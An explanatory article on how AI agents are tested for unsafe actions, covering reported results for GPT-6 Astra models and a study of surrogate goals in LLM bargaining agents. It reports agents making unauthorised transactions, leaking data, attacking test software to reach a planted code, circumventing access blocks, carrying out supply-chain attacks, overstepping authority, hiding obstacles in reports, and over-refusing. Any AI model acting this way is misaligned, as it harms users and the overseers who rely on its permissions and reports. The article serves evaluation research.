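OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before making a purchase. OpenAI tested the model in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, where every task had a safe solution. The table shows how often GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused unwanted outcomes, with and without the policy in their instructions.

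| Outcome | Sol without policy | Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The instructions alone cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by four fifths, to about Astra's rate without them. They made little difference to Astra except on transactions, and almost none on leaked data, perhaps because an agent often doesn't realise that it is about to leak something and so has no reason to ask. These results cover only unwanted outcomes, so an agent that abandoned half its tasks or kept asking needless questions could score just as well.

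OpenAI also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training, and tested whether the effect carried over to a new situation. The test used extremely hard hacking exercises in which the model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI planted a second code in the surrounding test software, where it was easier to reach but off limits. Sol made a substantial attack on this software in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the exercises honestly. The two models differ in many other ways, so the difference in their behaviour can't be attributed to the penalties alone. OpenAI also cautions that the test covers only two planted targets.

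Astra did less well when it met an ordinary obstacle such as an "access denied" message. It looked for a way around the obstacle in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes. The rate may also be lower in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests.

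An outside test using simulated attacks gave a less favourable result. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing hard tasks without help, but OpenAI shelved it in September instead of releasing it in October as planned. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a *Wall Street Journal* report, gives two reasons. The model was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it was worse at staying within its authority. It went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

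Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". The new model was less lazy, meaning it was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. The same persistence can help an agent get past a software bug or a restriction, so rewarding persistence requires some way to distinguish the two. Jain did not say whether a particular reward had caused the problem.

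In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on this problem, called "blocker deception". A reward that relied on the agent's own reports could encourage such omissions, because a report that mentions no obstacles looks more like success.

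Other developers also struggle to combine safety with useful work. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested agents on 2,787 families of matched tasks, measuring how often they completed authorised work and blocked hidden harm. No system was consistently good at both. With an add-on that corrects their reasoning, agents completed authorised work more often in all ten set-ups tested, and in eight of them blocked hidden harm at least as well as before.

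### Testing for spill-over with surrogate goals

Few of these studies closely examine how a safety measure changes behaviour in unrelated situations. A good model for such tests comes from April 2026 research on a different problem, which is what an agent should do when somebody threatens its user.

Suppose Bob's agent runs his business, and a competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100 and Bob's reputation suffers. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to make such failures less harmful. Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money. The agent cares about preventing this exactly as much as it cares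 about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, but if she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

Despite its name, a surrogate goal is almost the opposite of a surrogate term, because it doesn't measure anything the user cares about. It deflects threats because Bob doesn't care whether Alice burns her money. It also works only if Alice believes the agent will respond to both threats in the same way.

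Oesterheld and colleagues gave language models this goal in four ways:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model to imitate suitable responses to threats of burning money.
- A three-step program first asked the model whether a message contained such a threat, then had it rewrite the threat as an ordinary one, and finally asked for a response to the rewritten version. Each step was a separate conversation, so the model didn't know in the last step that the original threat was harmless to the user.
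- A variant of the three-step program used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

None of the four uses a reward. The fine-tuned models learned from example outputs rather than from scores for their actions. The results are therefore not evidence of how surrogate terms behave, but the same tests would work equally well for evaluating a surrogate term.

The main test used 101 scenarios, such as a fraudulent company pressing a restaurant owner to buy a directory listing. Each scenario included an ordinary threat and a threat to burn the same amount of money. The researchers asked each model for 20 responses to each threat and compared how often it gave in. They first had to adjust the prompts because some models never gave in to any threat, and such a model would treat both kinds of threat identically even without a surrogate goal.

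They squared the difference in each scenario and averaged the results. Comparing overall rates would have hidden some errors. For example, a model might give in to the ordinary threat only in the first of two scenarios, and to the threat to burn money only in the second. Its overall rate would be 50% for both threats, although it got both scenarios wrong.

Small samples also produce differences by chance. With 20 responses to each threat, a model that gives in to each exactly half the time would show an average squared difference of 0.025, the same as a real change of about 16 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues corrected for this chance variation, which is why some of their estimates are slightly below zero.

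They then looked for changes in situations where the surrogate goal should make no difference:

- Ordinary threats, to which the model should respond as before.
- Pointless threats, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, which should not become more effective.
- Burning money without any threat, in 1,216 scenarios. For example, an agent might waste resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes.
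- Standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness, and questions about the model's opinions.

The third test is especially useful because it includes what the agent has learned to respond to, but not the circumstances in which it should respond. The table shows these results next to those of the main test. The percentages are rough conversions from the squared differences.

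| Method | Matching responses to the two threats | Change in behaviour when money burns without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, immediate answer | Much worse | Over 10% |
| Prompt, reasoning before the answer | Much worse | Slightly over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning did best on the main test and left responses to ordinary threats unchanged, but it altered the model's behaviour towards burning money in general. Testing only threats would not have revealed this side effect, and fine-tuning would have looked like the best choice. The three-step program avoided most of the side effect because it passes a message on unchanged when it finds no threat to burn money.

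The simple prompt had the widest side effects, and they varied by model. It made Claude 3 Opus noticeably worse on the standard tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. GPT-4's scores did not drop, but it refused far more of the questions about its opinions. Testing one model on one kind of question would have missed one of these problems. Fine-tuning and the three-step program had little or no effect on the standard tests.

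The comparison between those two methods is weaker than it appears in the table. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step program gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The evidence for the three-step program therefore comes from other, stronger models. With GPT-3.5, training on the model's own responses worked better than training on GPT-4's, which is consistent with the finding that safety examples harm reasoning less when they resemble the model's usual output.

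A developer could test a reward for asking permission in the same way. The main test would pair purchases the user has authorised with otherwise identical ones the user hasn't. The spill-over tests would include tasks that mention money but involve no spending, such as summarising a bank statement, to see whether the agent had started asking permission for those too.

Matched pairs are harder to construct when the agent can do more than say yes or no. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a user who could answer a threat of negative advertisements by running positive ones. If the threat is instead to burn money, the equivalent response is unclear, so there is nothing definite to compare the agent's behaviour with.
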